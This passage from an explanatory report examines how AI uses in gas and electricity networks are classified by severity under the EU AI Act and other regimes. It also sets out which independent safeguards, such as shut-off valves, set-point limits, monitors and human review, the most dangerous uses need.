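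The solution is to ask for evidence that a company can produce. Ringstad and colleagues recommend assessing AI as part of the safety barriers at a particular installation, and criticise methods that test the model in isolation. They also think current approaches rely too heavily on human operators as the last barrier. A promise that somebody will watch the screen should therefore count for little unless the company can show that this person would notice a fault in time and could respond to it.

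With both triggers, the five example uses would need different evidence:

| Use | What triggers the duty | Evidence to produce first |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Pressure controller | One failure could kill ten or more | The pressure limit and shut-off valve work without the model |
| (b) Leak ranking | Total harm across the network | The model leaves fewer dangerous leaks waiting than the old ranking |
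| (c) Anomaly detector | One failure could contribute to a large blackout | Staff have other alarms and would notice if the detector stopped working |
| (d) Demand forecaster | One failure could contribute to a large blackout | Reserve power and automatic disconnection do not depend on the forecast |
| (e) Customer assistant | Total harm across all conversations | The share of gas reports it misses, and what happens to those customers |

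One accident caused by the forecaster could kill far more people than one caused by the customer assistant, but the forecaster's evidence may be easier to produce because grid operators can test their reserves. The assistant might need more work, because if it receives 1,000 reports of gas a year and misses one in 50, the company has to find out what happened to 20 customers.

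## How laws and regulatory bodies classify AI in energy

Because neither engineers nor lawmakers can reliably measure an AI system's failure rate, laws that cover AI in energy mostly classify systems by their purpose, what could happen if they failed, or the size of the equipment around them.

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most detailed of these laws. It does not apply in Britain, where SGN runs its pressure controllers, but it would cover the Upredict software that Utonomy and Delgaz Grid plan to add in Romania. The Act classifies energy systems only as high-risk or not, with no scale of severity. The supplier of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document how it works and make human oversight possible.

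### The EU test for gas, heating and electricity

Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system in energy is high-risk if its supplier intends it as a safety component for managing and operating the supply of gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 55*, justifies this by the severity of a failure, which could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic life. During negotiations, members of the European Parliament worked on separating software that manages infrastructure from software that keeps it safe, according to Digital Watch's *The AI Act's fine line on critical infrastructure*. Most difficult cases still depend on that distinction.

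The Act defines a safety component in two ways. The purpose-based definition covers a component whose supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The consequence-based definition covers a component whose failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) compare purpose-based and consequence-based classification. A supplier has a lot of control over the purpose-based result, because its own instructions, technical documents and sales materials define the system's intended purpose. It has less control over the consequence-based result, which depends on the system's design and the effects of its failures.

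The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. For infrastructure, it reads the Act narrowly, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains. A safety component has to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly, through at least one of six safety functions:

- watching for situations that could directly lead to physical harm
- detecting a need for maintenance that could directly compromise physical integrity if nobody acted on it
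- preventing physical harm by directly protecting the infrastructure
- controlling or limiting possible harm
- reducing the consequences of harm
- controlling or supervising another system that has a safety function

The draft also requires the operator to be a "critical entity", a company that a national government has designated under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Governments choose these companies partly by how many people depend on them and how much damage an interruption would do, so the test considers the severity of losing the whole service. A small gas distributor without a designation could use the same pressure controller as a large, designated one and stay outside the high-risk class, even though an explosion would do the same damage to a house in either network.

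*EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026), an analysis by Modulos, which sells compliance software, argues that the critical-entity condition goes beyond the Act's plain wording. It also notes that, as of May, many utilities had not yet been designated as critical entities. Operators do not have to tell their AI suppliers whether they have been designated, so a supplier may not know which customers' use makes its product high-risk. Customers can avoid this problem by requiring high-risk compliance in their contracts.

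### What has become law

The EU has adopted the amending regulation but apparently not the guidelines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, took effect on 27 July. It postponed the duties for high-risk energy systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were missing. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

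Consultation on the guidelines ran until 23 July, a month longer than first planned. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) still described them as a draft in early September, and no final version seems to have followed. Even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

McCann FitzGerald notes that the high-risk requirements don't apply to systems already in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities have to bring theirs into line by August 2030. A private gas company that installed a controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the requirements. Someone would also have to decide whether retraining the model counts as a significant design change.

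### The Commission's own examples

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page sorts a number of systems into those in scope and those out of scope:

| System | High-risk? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| AI pressure sensor for drinking water | Yes | It meets the definition of a safety component |
| Predictive maintenance for gas pipelines | No | It does not directly control safety functions, and existing safety systems work independently |
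| Anomaly detector that supports decisions on grid stability, load or shutdowns | Yes | The decisions concern critical functions |
| Anomaly detector whose findings staff check | No | It only adds to the information staff use |
| Detector that warns staff of coming outages | No | It is one precaution among several, and a false warning causes no outage |
| Energy demand forecast | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
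| Forecast of grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | There is no direct link to harm |

The pipeline example gives credit for independent safeguards, much as layer-of-protection analysis does. But a valve that closes after a pipe breaks cannot protect people from the first fireball. If the model is used to find weak pipe before it breaks, the independent safeguard must be another way of finding it, such as regular inspection. A company that cut its inspections because it trusted the model would lose both that safeguard and the reason for leaving the model out of the high-risk class.

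The two anomaly detectors are harder to tell apart. Both look for unusual patterns in data from a working grid and pass them to people. The in-scope detector supports decisions about critical functions, while the excluded one gives staff findings to check, which might guide later improvements to the grid. Distinguishing live operation from later analysis would make sense, but the Commission does not do so clearly, so a supplier could describe the same product either way.

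The Commission excludes the outage detector from the high-risk class partly because a false warning would not cause an outage. This reason doesn't address missed warnings, which are more dangerous, as in the 2003 blackout, when FirstEnergy's alarms had stalled. The Commission does count missed warnings elsewhere. It classes a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk because staff might otherwise not learn of a collapse in time. Like the outage detector, that system only detects a danger, and the bridge can operate without it.

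Detection is treated differently again in heating plants, where patrol robots are out of scope because they can detect a problem but cannot intervene. Watching for danger is nevertheless the first of the six safety functions.

The Commission accepts that an error in the imbalance forecast could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but still excludes the forecast from the class. A severe possible outcome is therefore not enough, because the error must also lead to the harm in few steps. This requirement keeps the class from covering every forecast in the industry, and grid operators do hold reserves because forecasts are often wrong. It works badly when the forecast error itself uses up the reserves, or when software acts on the forecast without a person in between.

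### Can a pressure controller escape as optimisation?

A company that buys an AI pressure controller to cut leakage can truthfully call it an optimiser. That description would probably keep the controller out of the high-risk class under the purpose-based definition alone. The draft guidelines for infrastructure also exclude software that improves performance, efficiency or cost without directly protecting anything.

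The July amendment makes that argument much weaker. It added three paragraphs to Article 6 of the Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and two of them affect optimisers. Under paragraph 1a, AI used solely for purposes such as optimisation, convenience or service efficiency is not a safety component if those purposes are unrelated to safety. As an exception, paragraph 1b classifies any AI whose failure "would endanger health and safety" as a safety component, even if its only purpose is to save gas.

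The amendment was meant to narrow the high-risk class. According to its preamble, the old definition could make systems high-risk without enough justification. Lawmakers still kept the consequence-based route, and for good reason. If classification depended only on the supplier's stated purpose, two identical controllers could fall into different classes because one was marketed for safety and the other for methane control.

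Several of the European Commission's examples also point towards including the controller. One, in its chapter on regulated products, is AI that makes household gas appliances burn fuel more efficiently. Efficiency is not a safety function, but the AI is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a failure of the AI could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. Software that only plans heating times is not a safety component, because the worst result of a failure is a cold house or a higher bill.

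A traffic control system on the Commission's infrastructure list is an even closer match. One of its main benefits is smoother traffic, but it is high-risk because a fault could cause collisions. Software that only analyses traffic flow, without changing signals, is out of scope. A pressure controller resembles the traffic control system because it changes the set points itself. It would also be odd to classify an AI sensor that measures water pressure as high-risk but not an AI controller that changes gas pressure.

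A gas company could answer that the appliance example belongs to a different part of the Act. For infrastructure, the preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need to work, so a controller that lowers leakage would not qualify because it protects nobody directly. This argument is serious, and the draft guidelines rely on the same idea. But a preamble cannot override an article, and paragraph 1b is newer than the draft. The Commission will have to explain how its narrow reading fits the amended text.

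The company's better argument relies on the shut-off valve. If the valve measures the pressure itself and closes when it gets too high, a bad set point may cause nothing worse than extra leakage. The Commission's draft requires more than a theoretical possibility of failure, and the failure must endanger somebody in the setting where the product operates. But the draft also defines endangerment as an increase in hazard, and a controller that makes the valve act more often increases the hazard somewhat, even if the valve nearly always closes.

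The Act does not say which safeguards to assume are working, although that assumption can decide the class. The approach suggested earlier assumes that safeguards sharing a part with the AI fail and independent ones work. Under that approach, the controller would be high-risk at a station like Winthrop Avenue, but possibly not at one with independent safeguards. However, a supplier has to classify the controller before it knows every station where customers will install it. The supplier should therefore assume that the controller is high-risk unless it sells the controller only with an independent valve.

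AI is also high-risk if it is a safety component of pressure equipment, which is covered by separate EU safety laws, and the equipment requires an outside assessment. Duties for these systems begin on 2 August 2028. They could affect a company that builds AI into regulator stations, whether or not its customers are critical entities.

### The five uses under the EU test

These classifications assume that the operator is a designated critical entity:

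| Use | Likely result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Pressure controller | High-risk | Whether an independent valve means that a bad set point cannot endanger homes |
| (b) Leak ranking | Probably high-risk | Whether it helps find dangerous leaks or only schedules routine work |
| (c) Anomaly detector | Uncertain | Whether staff use it for live decisions on grid stability |
| (d) Demand forecaster | Not high-risk | Whether separate systems still handle safety |
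| (e) Customer assistant | Probably not high-risk | Whether handling gas reports counts as operating the supply |

The leak ranking and the excluded pipeline tool both help a company plan maintenance, but no automatic device protects the house next to a leaking pipe. If crews go only where the model sends them, its ranking determines which dangers they deal with first, and the second of the six functions seems to describe it well.

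The supplier's description could decide how the anomaly detector in use (c) is classified. The detector flags readings to control-room staff as they work, so it is closer to the in-scope example. But a supplier that wants the lighter treatment will be tempted to write that the product merely enriches the staff's decisions.

The customer assistant shows a gap in coverage. Billing is not a safety function, and no example on the Commission's list resembles a chatbot that receives reports of gas. If the assistant failed, it could delay a repair crew, which might satisfy the consequence-based definition. But the assistant must also be part of the management and operation of the gas supply, and a company could reasonably argue that customer service is not. The US military matrix gave this assistant the same strict index as the pressure controller.

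The EU test gives the same result for a controller serving 50 homes as for one serving 50,000 if both operators are critical entities. It therefore helps in deciding which systems need an assessment, but not which to assess first.

### Where environmental harm counts

The high-risk test for energy does not include harm to the environment. Both definitions of a safety component refer to people and property. The European Commission also excludes purely financial loss from "endangerment", so the value of gas lost in a leak would not help a system qualify as high-risk.

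Suppose independent valves prevent a pressure controller from endangering any home, but the controller keeps the pressure slightly too high in 200 districts. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, this released an extra 1,000 tonnes of methane a year. That leakage alone would not make the controller high-risk, and neither would much more leakage, as long as it endangered nobody nearby.

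The environment does appear in the Act's definition of a serious incident. Under Article 73, the supplier of a high-risk system has to report such incidents to the national regulatory body, and the deadline depends on the kind of harm:

| Incident | Latest report after the supplier or operator learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
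| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

The supplier has to report sooner if it has established that the AI probably caused the incident. It may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

If a high-risk AI system had caused the 112-day Aliso Canyon leak, the supplier would have had 15 days to report it. For the Merrimack Valley accident, which killed one person, the limit would have been ten days. The two-day limit is harder to apply. A ten-hour national blackout is clearly serious, but a supplier could argue that the disruption was not irreversible because power came back.

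The reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, so environmental harm triggers it only if the system is already classified as high-risk for some other reason. The supplier of the leaking controller in the example would not have to report the leak under Article 73, however much methane escaped. Gas companies must still measure methane and repair leaks under a separate 2024 EU regulation, but that regulation does not classify the software.

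Overlapping laws can narrow the duty further. If the supplier of an energy system already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* points out that energy companies must already report disruptions to essential services under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. If a gas company built its own AI controller and the regulatory body accepted the Directive's reporting duty as equivalent, a large leak that interrupted nobody's supply could fall outside both duties.

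The law uses severity to justify its strictest class for infrastructure, so the omission of serious environmental harm from its consequence-based definition is a weakness. Adding that harm would fix the problem, but lawmakers would need to set a threshold, because otherwise almost any controller on a leaky gas network could qualify.

### Other ways of drawing the line

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, has a class called high-impact AI. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 uses the same term, but its rules apply only to AI that federal agencies use. Some of those agencies, such as the Bonneville Power Administration in the Pacific Northwest, run power lines.

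In North America, NERC's mandatory standard CIP-002 rates computer systems by their possible effect on the grid, whether or not they contain AI. In Britain, Ofgem issued the second version of its AI guidance in May 2026. New York opened an inquiry in September 2026 and introduced a reporting duty for utilities.

| Scheme | Who has the duties | What triggers the stricter duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI suppliers and operators | A safety purpose, or a failure that would endanger people or property |
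| South Korea's high-impact AI | Companies that develop AI or offer it in products and services | Use in a listed field, including energy supply, with a possible significant effect on life, physical safety or basic rights |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | An output that is the principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, safety or critical infrastructure |
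| CIP-002 | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | The size and role of the facilities that the system could disrupt |
| Ofgem's guidance | British energy companies | No fixed class; precautions increase with the likelihood and impact of harm |
| New York's reporting duty | Utilities | Being a utility; the duty is to report |

South Korea classifies AI systems first by field and then by possible harm. Its definition of energy includes fuel, heat and electricity, so the pressure controller would be a strong candidate for the high-impact class. Calling the controller an optimiser would not exempt it, because the definition does not depend on a safety purpose. The demand forecaster is a less clear case, because someone would have to judge whether a bad forecast significantly affects life or safety when reserves are available.

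Under the US memorandum, M-25-21, classification depends more on how people use the output. If crews follow a leak ranking from top to bottom, the ranking is the principal basis for their decisions. It might not be if engineers inspect every leak themselves and use the model only as a second opinion. Like control authority in the US military matrix, this test is difficult to apply in practice because staff who are supposed to check a model can gradually start to follow it. The 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced listed significant environmental damage among the harms that triggered its safety rules, but the current definition of high-impact AI does not mention the environment.

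CIP-002 sets numerical thresholds, while the other schemes use descriptive terms. In version 5.1a, a control centre that balances at least 3,000 megawatts of generation is rated high-impact, and a power station of at least 1,500 megawatts can be medium-impact. A computer system gets the facility's rating if its loss, failure or misuse would harm the facility's operation within 15 minutes of when it is needed. Operators may not cite backup equipment to claim a lower effect. The standard classifies systems almost entirely by consequence, much as US pipeline rules do when they assign high consequence areas.

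Under CIP-002, an anomaly detector that staff in a large control centre rely on from minute to minute would probably get a high rating, but a day-ahead demand forecaster probably would not, since its errors take hours to matter. The 15-minute limit is easy to apply, but it misses slow harm, such as a forecast that leaves the grid short of power stations the next evening. CIP-002 also does not cover gas networks, and its ratings lead to cybersecurity duties, which can protect a model against intruders but do not stop it from making dangerous mistakes.

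For the power station, CIP-002 counts a system only if it could affect at least 1,500 megawatts of generation within 15 minutes. Separate controllers for small units can therefore fall below this threshold even when a single controller shared by all the units would meet it. The EU test would benefit from a similar rule for copies of one AI model, so that a fault affecting copies in 200 gas districts counts as one large failure.

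Ofgem's approach is the most flexible. A company has to consider the customer assistant's missed gas reports even though they aren't on any list, and it can count a good valve as reducing the risk. But two companies with the same controller could disagree about how likely it is to fail. Fixed classes avoid that problem by ignoring likelihood, which is reasonable for deciding who has to produce evidence but too crude for deciding what the evidence should show.

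New York's reporting duty could help supply the missing estimates of how likely failures are. The EU requires reports only after serious harm. If utilities also reported near misses, such as when a valve prevents a bad set point from causing harm, regulatory bodies could count failures well before one killed anyone.

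## Which safeguards the most dangerous uses need

When a use falls in a high-severity class, the company should usually start with the safeguards that depend least on the AI, because a fault in the model, its data or its network connection cannot disable them. Mechanical valves are the most independent. Fixed limits and separate monitors come next, then people, whose judgement the AI's output can sway. Staged deployment and incident reporting cannot stop an accident that has already begun, but they can reveal a fault before it does much harm.

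### Mechanical protection

The gas pressure itself can operate a relief valve or a shut-off valve, so both protect against a set point that is too high, whether the cause is a bad forecast, a false sensor reading or an attacker.

Relief valves and shut-off valves fail if they measure pressure in the wrong pipe or seize up during years without use. A relief valve also has to be large enough to vent all the gas that a fully open pressure regulator can deliver. Both valves do some harm even when they work. The relief valve releases methane, and the shut-off valve cuts off the district's gas, after which technicians usually have to visit every home before turning it back on. Staff who have been through that have a reason to set the closing pressure too high. Neither valve helps when a leak has been given the wrong priority.

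### The rules after Merrimack Valley

After the 2018 accident, the NTSB (2019) asked PHMSA to require low-pressure networks to have overpressure protection "that cannot be defeated by a single operator error or equipment failure". It also asked PHMSA to warn gas companies and recommend a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow.

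Better valves address only part of what went wrong. Hall's *NTSB Investigation and Findings* names weak engineering management as the probable cause and inadequate overpressure protection as a contributing cause.

Congress ordered new rules in 2020, and PHMSA's *Safety of Gas Distribution Pipelines and Other Pipeline Safety Initiatives* (2023) proposed them. *The Distribution Rule Advances* (Speicher, 2026) summarises the main points. A company that builds, replaces, moves or otherwise changes a regulator station serving a low-pressure network would have to add a second form of overpressure protection and monitor the pressure remotely. It would also have to keep records of set points and sensing lines, formally review significant changes that affect pressure control, and have a qualified person watch the pressure during construction that could cause overpressure.

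The rules are not yet final. An advisory committee backed the core proposals in May 2026, with conditions. Erin Kurilla of the American Public Gas Association estimates that the final rule will appear in the second quarter of 2027, according to ITS (2026), a training company. The hardest parts might not apply until about January 2028, more than nine years after the accident.

According to Speicher, PHMSA is considering letting companies use the same method of protection twice. This could defeat the purpose of the NTSB's recommendation. A second backup regulator at Winthrop Avenue would have opened like the other two if its sensing line had also run to the abandoned main. The rule would do more good if it required the two devices to measure pressure at different points.

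If the words "otherwise changed" stay in the rule, a company that adds an AI controller to an old station might have to upgrade the station's protection at the same time. PHMSA is also considering giving companies more time to upgrade existing stations, which include the ones with the oldest equipment.

### Fixed limits on what the AI may choose

A limit on the set point blocks a bad output before it reaches the pressure regulator. Conventional software can enforce the limit, or a mechanical stop can keep the valve from opening too far. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulatory body, describes this approach as feasible mainly for simple outputs, such as a setting within a range that engineers have shown to be safe. A pressure set point is a single value, so it suits this approach well.

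The limit does nothing if the regulator itself jams open. If the limit is stored in the same software as the model, an update or an intruder can change it. A series of set points can also be harmful even if each one is within the limit. Adelard warns that AI may be very sensitive to noise in its inputs, so its output can swing up and down while the true signal stays constant. A second limit, on how fast the set point may change, would reduce these swings.

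Adelard points out that even a random number generator would be safe if every number it could produce were harmless. The company therefore also has to show that the AI is better than a conventional controller.

Electricity grids need a more complicated limit, because whether a power line overloads depends on power flows elsewhere in the grid. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes designs that combine AI agents with conventional grid calculations, so that the agents' proposals stay within limits on voltage and temperature. GAIA, one of the systems it covers, only advises human dispatchers, who make the final decisions.

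*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) would go further and require a mathematical proof that the AI's actions will keep the grid within safe bounds. A separate program would check the proof before anyone installed the AI. Dalrymple argues that tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible situations, and that patches can create new dangers. For example, a rule against shutting down a power station when demand is high could block an emergency shutdown.

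A proof would cover untested situations, but only while the real grid matched the mathematical model, so Dalrymple would monitor whether it still does. Such monitoring would matter just as much for gas. In Lawrence, even a flawless proof could have failed to protect anyone if it was based on a map that showed the abandoned main as live.

### Separate monitors

A monitor watches the AI and takes control away from it when something looks wrong. Adelard describes three kinds, which would work like this for the pressure controller:

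| Monitor | What it checks | Example of a reason to hand over | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The AI's inputs and surroundings | The weather is colder than any in the training data | Each input looks normal, but the combination is new |
| Health | The AI's internal state | The model reports low confidence | The model is confident and wrong |
| Behaviour | The AI's outputs | The set point rises although the far end already has enough pressure | The output is wrong but plausible |

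The health monitor is the least independent, since it usually relies on the model. Adelard advises against treating a model's confidence score as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. The other two can be simple conventional programs, but they need their own sensors, because a monitor that reads the same false pressure as the AI won't detect the error.

Engineers must also decide how early the monitor should step in. If it acts only at the edge of the safe range, the pressure may pass the limit before the handover is complete. But Adelard notes that allowing only conditions already tested would remove much of the benefit of using AI.

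Adelard expects most AI systems to hand over to a person, because a conventional system probably couldn't do the same job. Gas pressure is easier for a conventional system to control, since gas networks have long run on settings that technicians choose by hand. A simple controller can return to the winter setting, which wastes some gas but keeps the farthest homes supplied. This would work even if 200 districts handed over on the same freezing night, when a control room could not take over all of them at once. The company has to update the winter setting as it changes the network, or the fallback becomes a hazard too.

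### What automated leak detection has caught

Pipeline companies have used automated monitors for decades, with mixed results. *Leak Detection Study* (Shaw, Phillips and colleagues, 2012) examined US incident reports from January 2010 to July 2012. Of 197 releases along the routes of oil and other liquid pipelines, leak detection software or the control system was first to identify 23, or 12%. Control-room staff were first to identify another 10, and members of the public 45.

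Some of these pipelines had no leak detection software. Where the software was working, it identified 17 of 86 releases, or 20%. On local gas networks, control rooms identified fewer than 1% of releases.

*Summary Comments Kiefner PHMSA Report* (2012), a response to a draft of the study, objected that some figures did not match and that the researchers had not worked out why the software missed so many releases. Part of the reason is that many releases are small, while basic monitoring of pressure and flow, as Shaw and colleagues explain, can at best catch large ruptures. Staff can also disbelieve a correct alarm, as they did at Marshall, the largest release in the data. The 12% therefore reflects the performance of people as well as software.

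False alarms are harder to count. The earlier figure of 99 false leak alarms in every 100 is one expert's estimate, not a measurement. Shaw and colleagues found that leak detection systems have no performance ratings that apply to every pipeline, and that more sensitive systems raise more false alarms. Suppose a pipeline leaks once in five years and its detector raises one false alarm a month. Staff would see 60 false alarms for every real one, even if the detector never missed a leak. An AI detector that halved the number of false alarms would still raise 30 for every real one.

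These figures predate modern AI, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count for AI leak detectors. But leaks still escape notice: a pipeline in Pennsylvania leaked jet fuel for at least 16 months before its operator repaired it in early 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Energy Transfer Fuel Leak in Pennsylvania Lasted 16 Months, PHMSA Says* (2025). Residents complained of a smell as early as September 2023, but the company found no leak then.

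People can still die after a leak has been found. *Performance of European cross-country oil pipelines* (Cech, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) records 14 deaths linked to spills since 1971. Twelve of them were in three fires that started hours or days after the spill had been found and the area marked off.

### Human approval

A person who approves each set point can block one that is obviously wrong, but only if they have information that the AI lacks and enough time to use it. If a model sends hourly set points to 200 districts, somebody has to check 4,800 a day, which takes more than 13 hours at ten seconds each. It would be better for a simple program to send only the unusual ones to a person.

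People also tend to accept what a computer suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. It would therefore be a mistake to design a control-room screen so that operators can accept a suggested set point with one click but must write a reason to reject it.

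Trained staff may do better than these experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found people relying too much on automated advice and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The four that found no such effect all used experts doing work that suited their jobs. But a task with frequent errors to correct is very different from supervising a pressure controller that may run for years without a dangerous error.

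Human supervisors can also respond too slowly. Among 68 of the liquid pipeline incidents that Shaw and colleagues studied, shutdown took less than 15 minutes in 32, 15 to 40 minutes in 27, and at least an hour in 8. In the Merrimack Valley, the fire department was receiving calls within 14 minutes of the first recorded rise in pressure. A person watching an AI pressure controller therefore can't replace a valve that closes automatically.

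### Staged deployment

A cautious company first lets the AI make recommendations while the old method stays in control. It then lets the AI control one district, and adds more only after checking the results. This exposes common faults early. It also limits the damage from a fault shared across districts, because an error in a model that runs in five districts can affect only those five, rather than 200.

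Rare faults can go undetected at every stage. A fault that appears only in cold that occurs one winter in ten has an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of staying hidden through a two-winter pilot. Engineers therefore also have to test the model on simulated cold snaps and sensor failures.

Norwegian companies have often neglected this kind of preparation. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), of the offshore safety authority Havtil, drew on audits and meetings with companies and suppliers since 2018. They found that user representatives sometimes joined projects late, or focused on normal operations rather than on how the system would perform in an accident. Some developers and managers seemed not to know the research on how badly people supervise automated systems. Suppliers did not always tell buyers when they changed a system.

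Lootz and colleagues also met developers who knew a lot about major accidents. They do not report how many projects had each problem. Havtil's inspectors choose whom to audit partly by risk, so their findings show that weak practice exists but not how common it is.

Havtil told companies in a May 2025 letter, *Follow-up of artificial intelligence and safety*, that tests must cover failures and accidents as well as normal conditions. Where the rules require a shutdown system to be independent, it must remain so when AI is added. Havtil enforced similar rules on automated drilling in February 2026, when it ordered the oil company Vår Energi to set criteria for testing its automated drilling systems and to show that the systems met the safety requirements before using them (Havtil, *Vår Energi risk assessment and qualification of automated drilling operations*, 2026).

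### Incident reporting

Reporting a failure can prevent the same one from happening elsewhere, though it cannot prevent the first. Near misses are especially useful to report because a good shut-off valve produces many of them for each accident. If the valve fails to close once in every 100 times it is needed, the company should expect 99 near misses, in which the valve closes, for each failure.

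Suppose bad set points cause three closures a year across 200 districts. The controller then sends each district a dangerous set point about once in 67 years. If the valves fail once in 100 demands, the company should expect an overpressure somewhere in its network about once in 33 years. An estimate from three events is rough, but it comes from the real network rather than an engineer's guess.

This requires recording each valve closure, with the set point and software version at the time. A mechanical valve with no data connection leaves no record until a technician visits. *Rethinking PHMSA Incident Data Through Detection Pathways* covers 1,976 US gas pipeline incidents from 2010 to 2024 and makes a similar point, that an incident enters the database only if somebody detects it and it is serious enough to report. A company with better sensors can therefore appear less safe than one that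 misses its failures.

Sharing the records is also difficult. According to an October 2025 workshop summarised in Havtil's *Can artificial intelligence help improve learning from incidents*, the most useful information about root causes is in companies' own reports, which are scattered across organisations and departments.

### Safeguards for the five uses

These are the safeguards that each of the example uses needs most:

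| Use | Main safeguard | Further safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Pressure controller | A shut-off valve with its own sensing line | Limits on the set point; a monitor that goes back to the winter setting |
| (b) Leak ranking | A rule that sends crews to certain leaks whatever their score | Random rechecks of low-ranked leaks |
| (c) Anomaly detector | Ordinary alarms that run on separate equipment | Regular test faults; a rule on when staff must act |
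| (d) Demand forecaster | Reserve power that does not depend on the forecast | A comparison with a simpler forecast |
| (e) Customer assistant | The gas emergency number, shown before the chat starts | A word filter that passes possible gas reports to a person |

The pressure controller needs the most equipment because it acts without approval, and a dangerous pressure can hurt people before anyone responds.

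For the leak ranking, the company needs a rule that the model cannot override, such as sending a crew at once if gas is entering a building. Random rechecks show how well the model ranks the other leaks. If crews recheck 300 randomly chosen low-ranked leaks and find no dangerous ones, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 low-ranked leaks are dangerous. The company has to repeat the check because leaks get worse.

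The danger with the anomaly detector is that it may fail to give a warning, so ordinary alarms have to keep working without it. They should not share its software, because one fault could then disable both. In 2003, FirstEnergy's backup server failed to restore alarms because it took over the same stalled alarm program from the main server.

Human review is a more useful safeguard for the demand-forecasting system, because schedulers usually have hours to correct a mistake. Staff could also compare the system's forecast with a simple one based on temperature and last week's demand. The simple forecast would be less accurate, but a large difference between the two would be a reason to look more closely.

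For the customer assistant, a conventional program can search each message for words such as "gas" and "smell". Passing on a billing complaint by mistake wastes a few minutes. The program would miss a customer who wrote only about rotten eggs, so the emergency number comes first.

### When a use changes class

Adding a short length of pipe can lower the severity class of the pressure controller. Suppose the shut-off valve and the pressure regulator share a sensing line. Engineers who assume that safeguards sharing a part fail together must then consider a false low reading that sends full pressure into 3,000 homes, which is Catastrophic on the US military's severity scale. If the company gives the valve its own line to the live main, the valve will close when the regulator gets a false low reading, and the homes will lose their gas. At a hypothetical cost of $100 to visit each home, the total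 is $300,000, which is Marginal as long as the cold harms nobody.

The valve does not lower the controller's index in the military's software matrix. But requiring a simple program to approve each set point would change it from 1 to the less strict 2, as long as several independent safeguards remain.

Later changes can undo either improvement:

| Change | Why the class may rise |
|---|---|
| A crew replaces the main but leaves the valve's sensing line on the old one | One false reading can again disable both devices |
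| An update lets the controller reopen the shut-off valve | The valve is no longer independent of the AI |
| A biomethane plant starts feeding gas in beyond the valve | Closing the valve no longer stops all the gas |
| The company extends the model from five districts to 200 | One fault can affect 40 times as many districts |
| Staff switch off old alarms because the AI detector works well | Nothing else warns them if the detector fails |

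Some of these changes are not to the AI itself, so a company that reviews a use's class only when it updates the model would miss them. The proposed US rule would require a formal review of significant changes that affect pressure control, which would be new for many of the roughly 1,500 companies that distribute gas. ITS reports that the advisory committee worried about how broad this duty should be, since "if everything is significant, then nothing is significant". A reasonable test is whether a change affects what the AI can control, how many homes it serves or what its safeguards depend on.

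Retraining needs a review even if it changes none of these. In conventional software, engineers can usually show that a correction doesn't affect the rest of the program. Adelard warns that new training data can change an AI's behaviour in seemingly unrelated ways, adding errors as well as removing them, so the company has to repeat far more of its tests. It can do this only if it knows about the update, so its contract should prevent the supplier from installing updates without the company's agreement.
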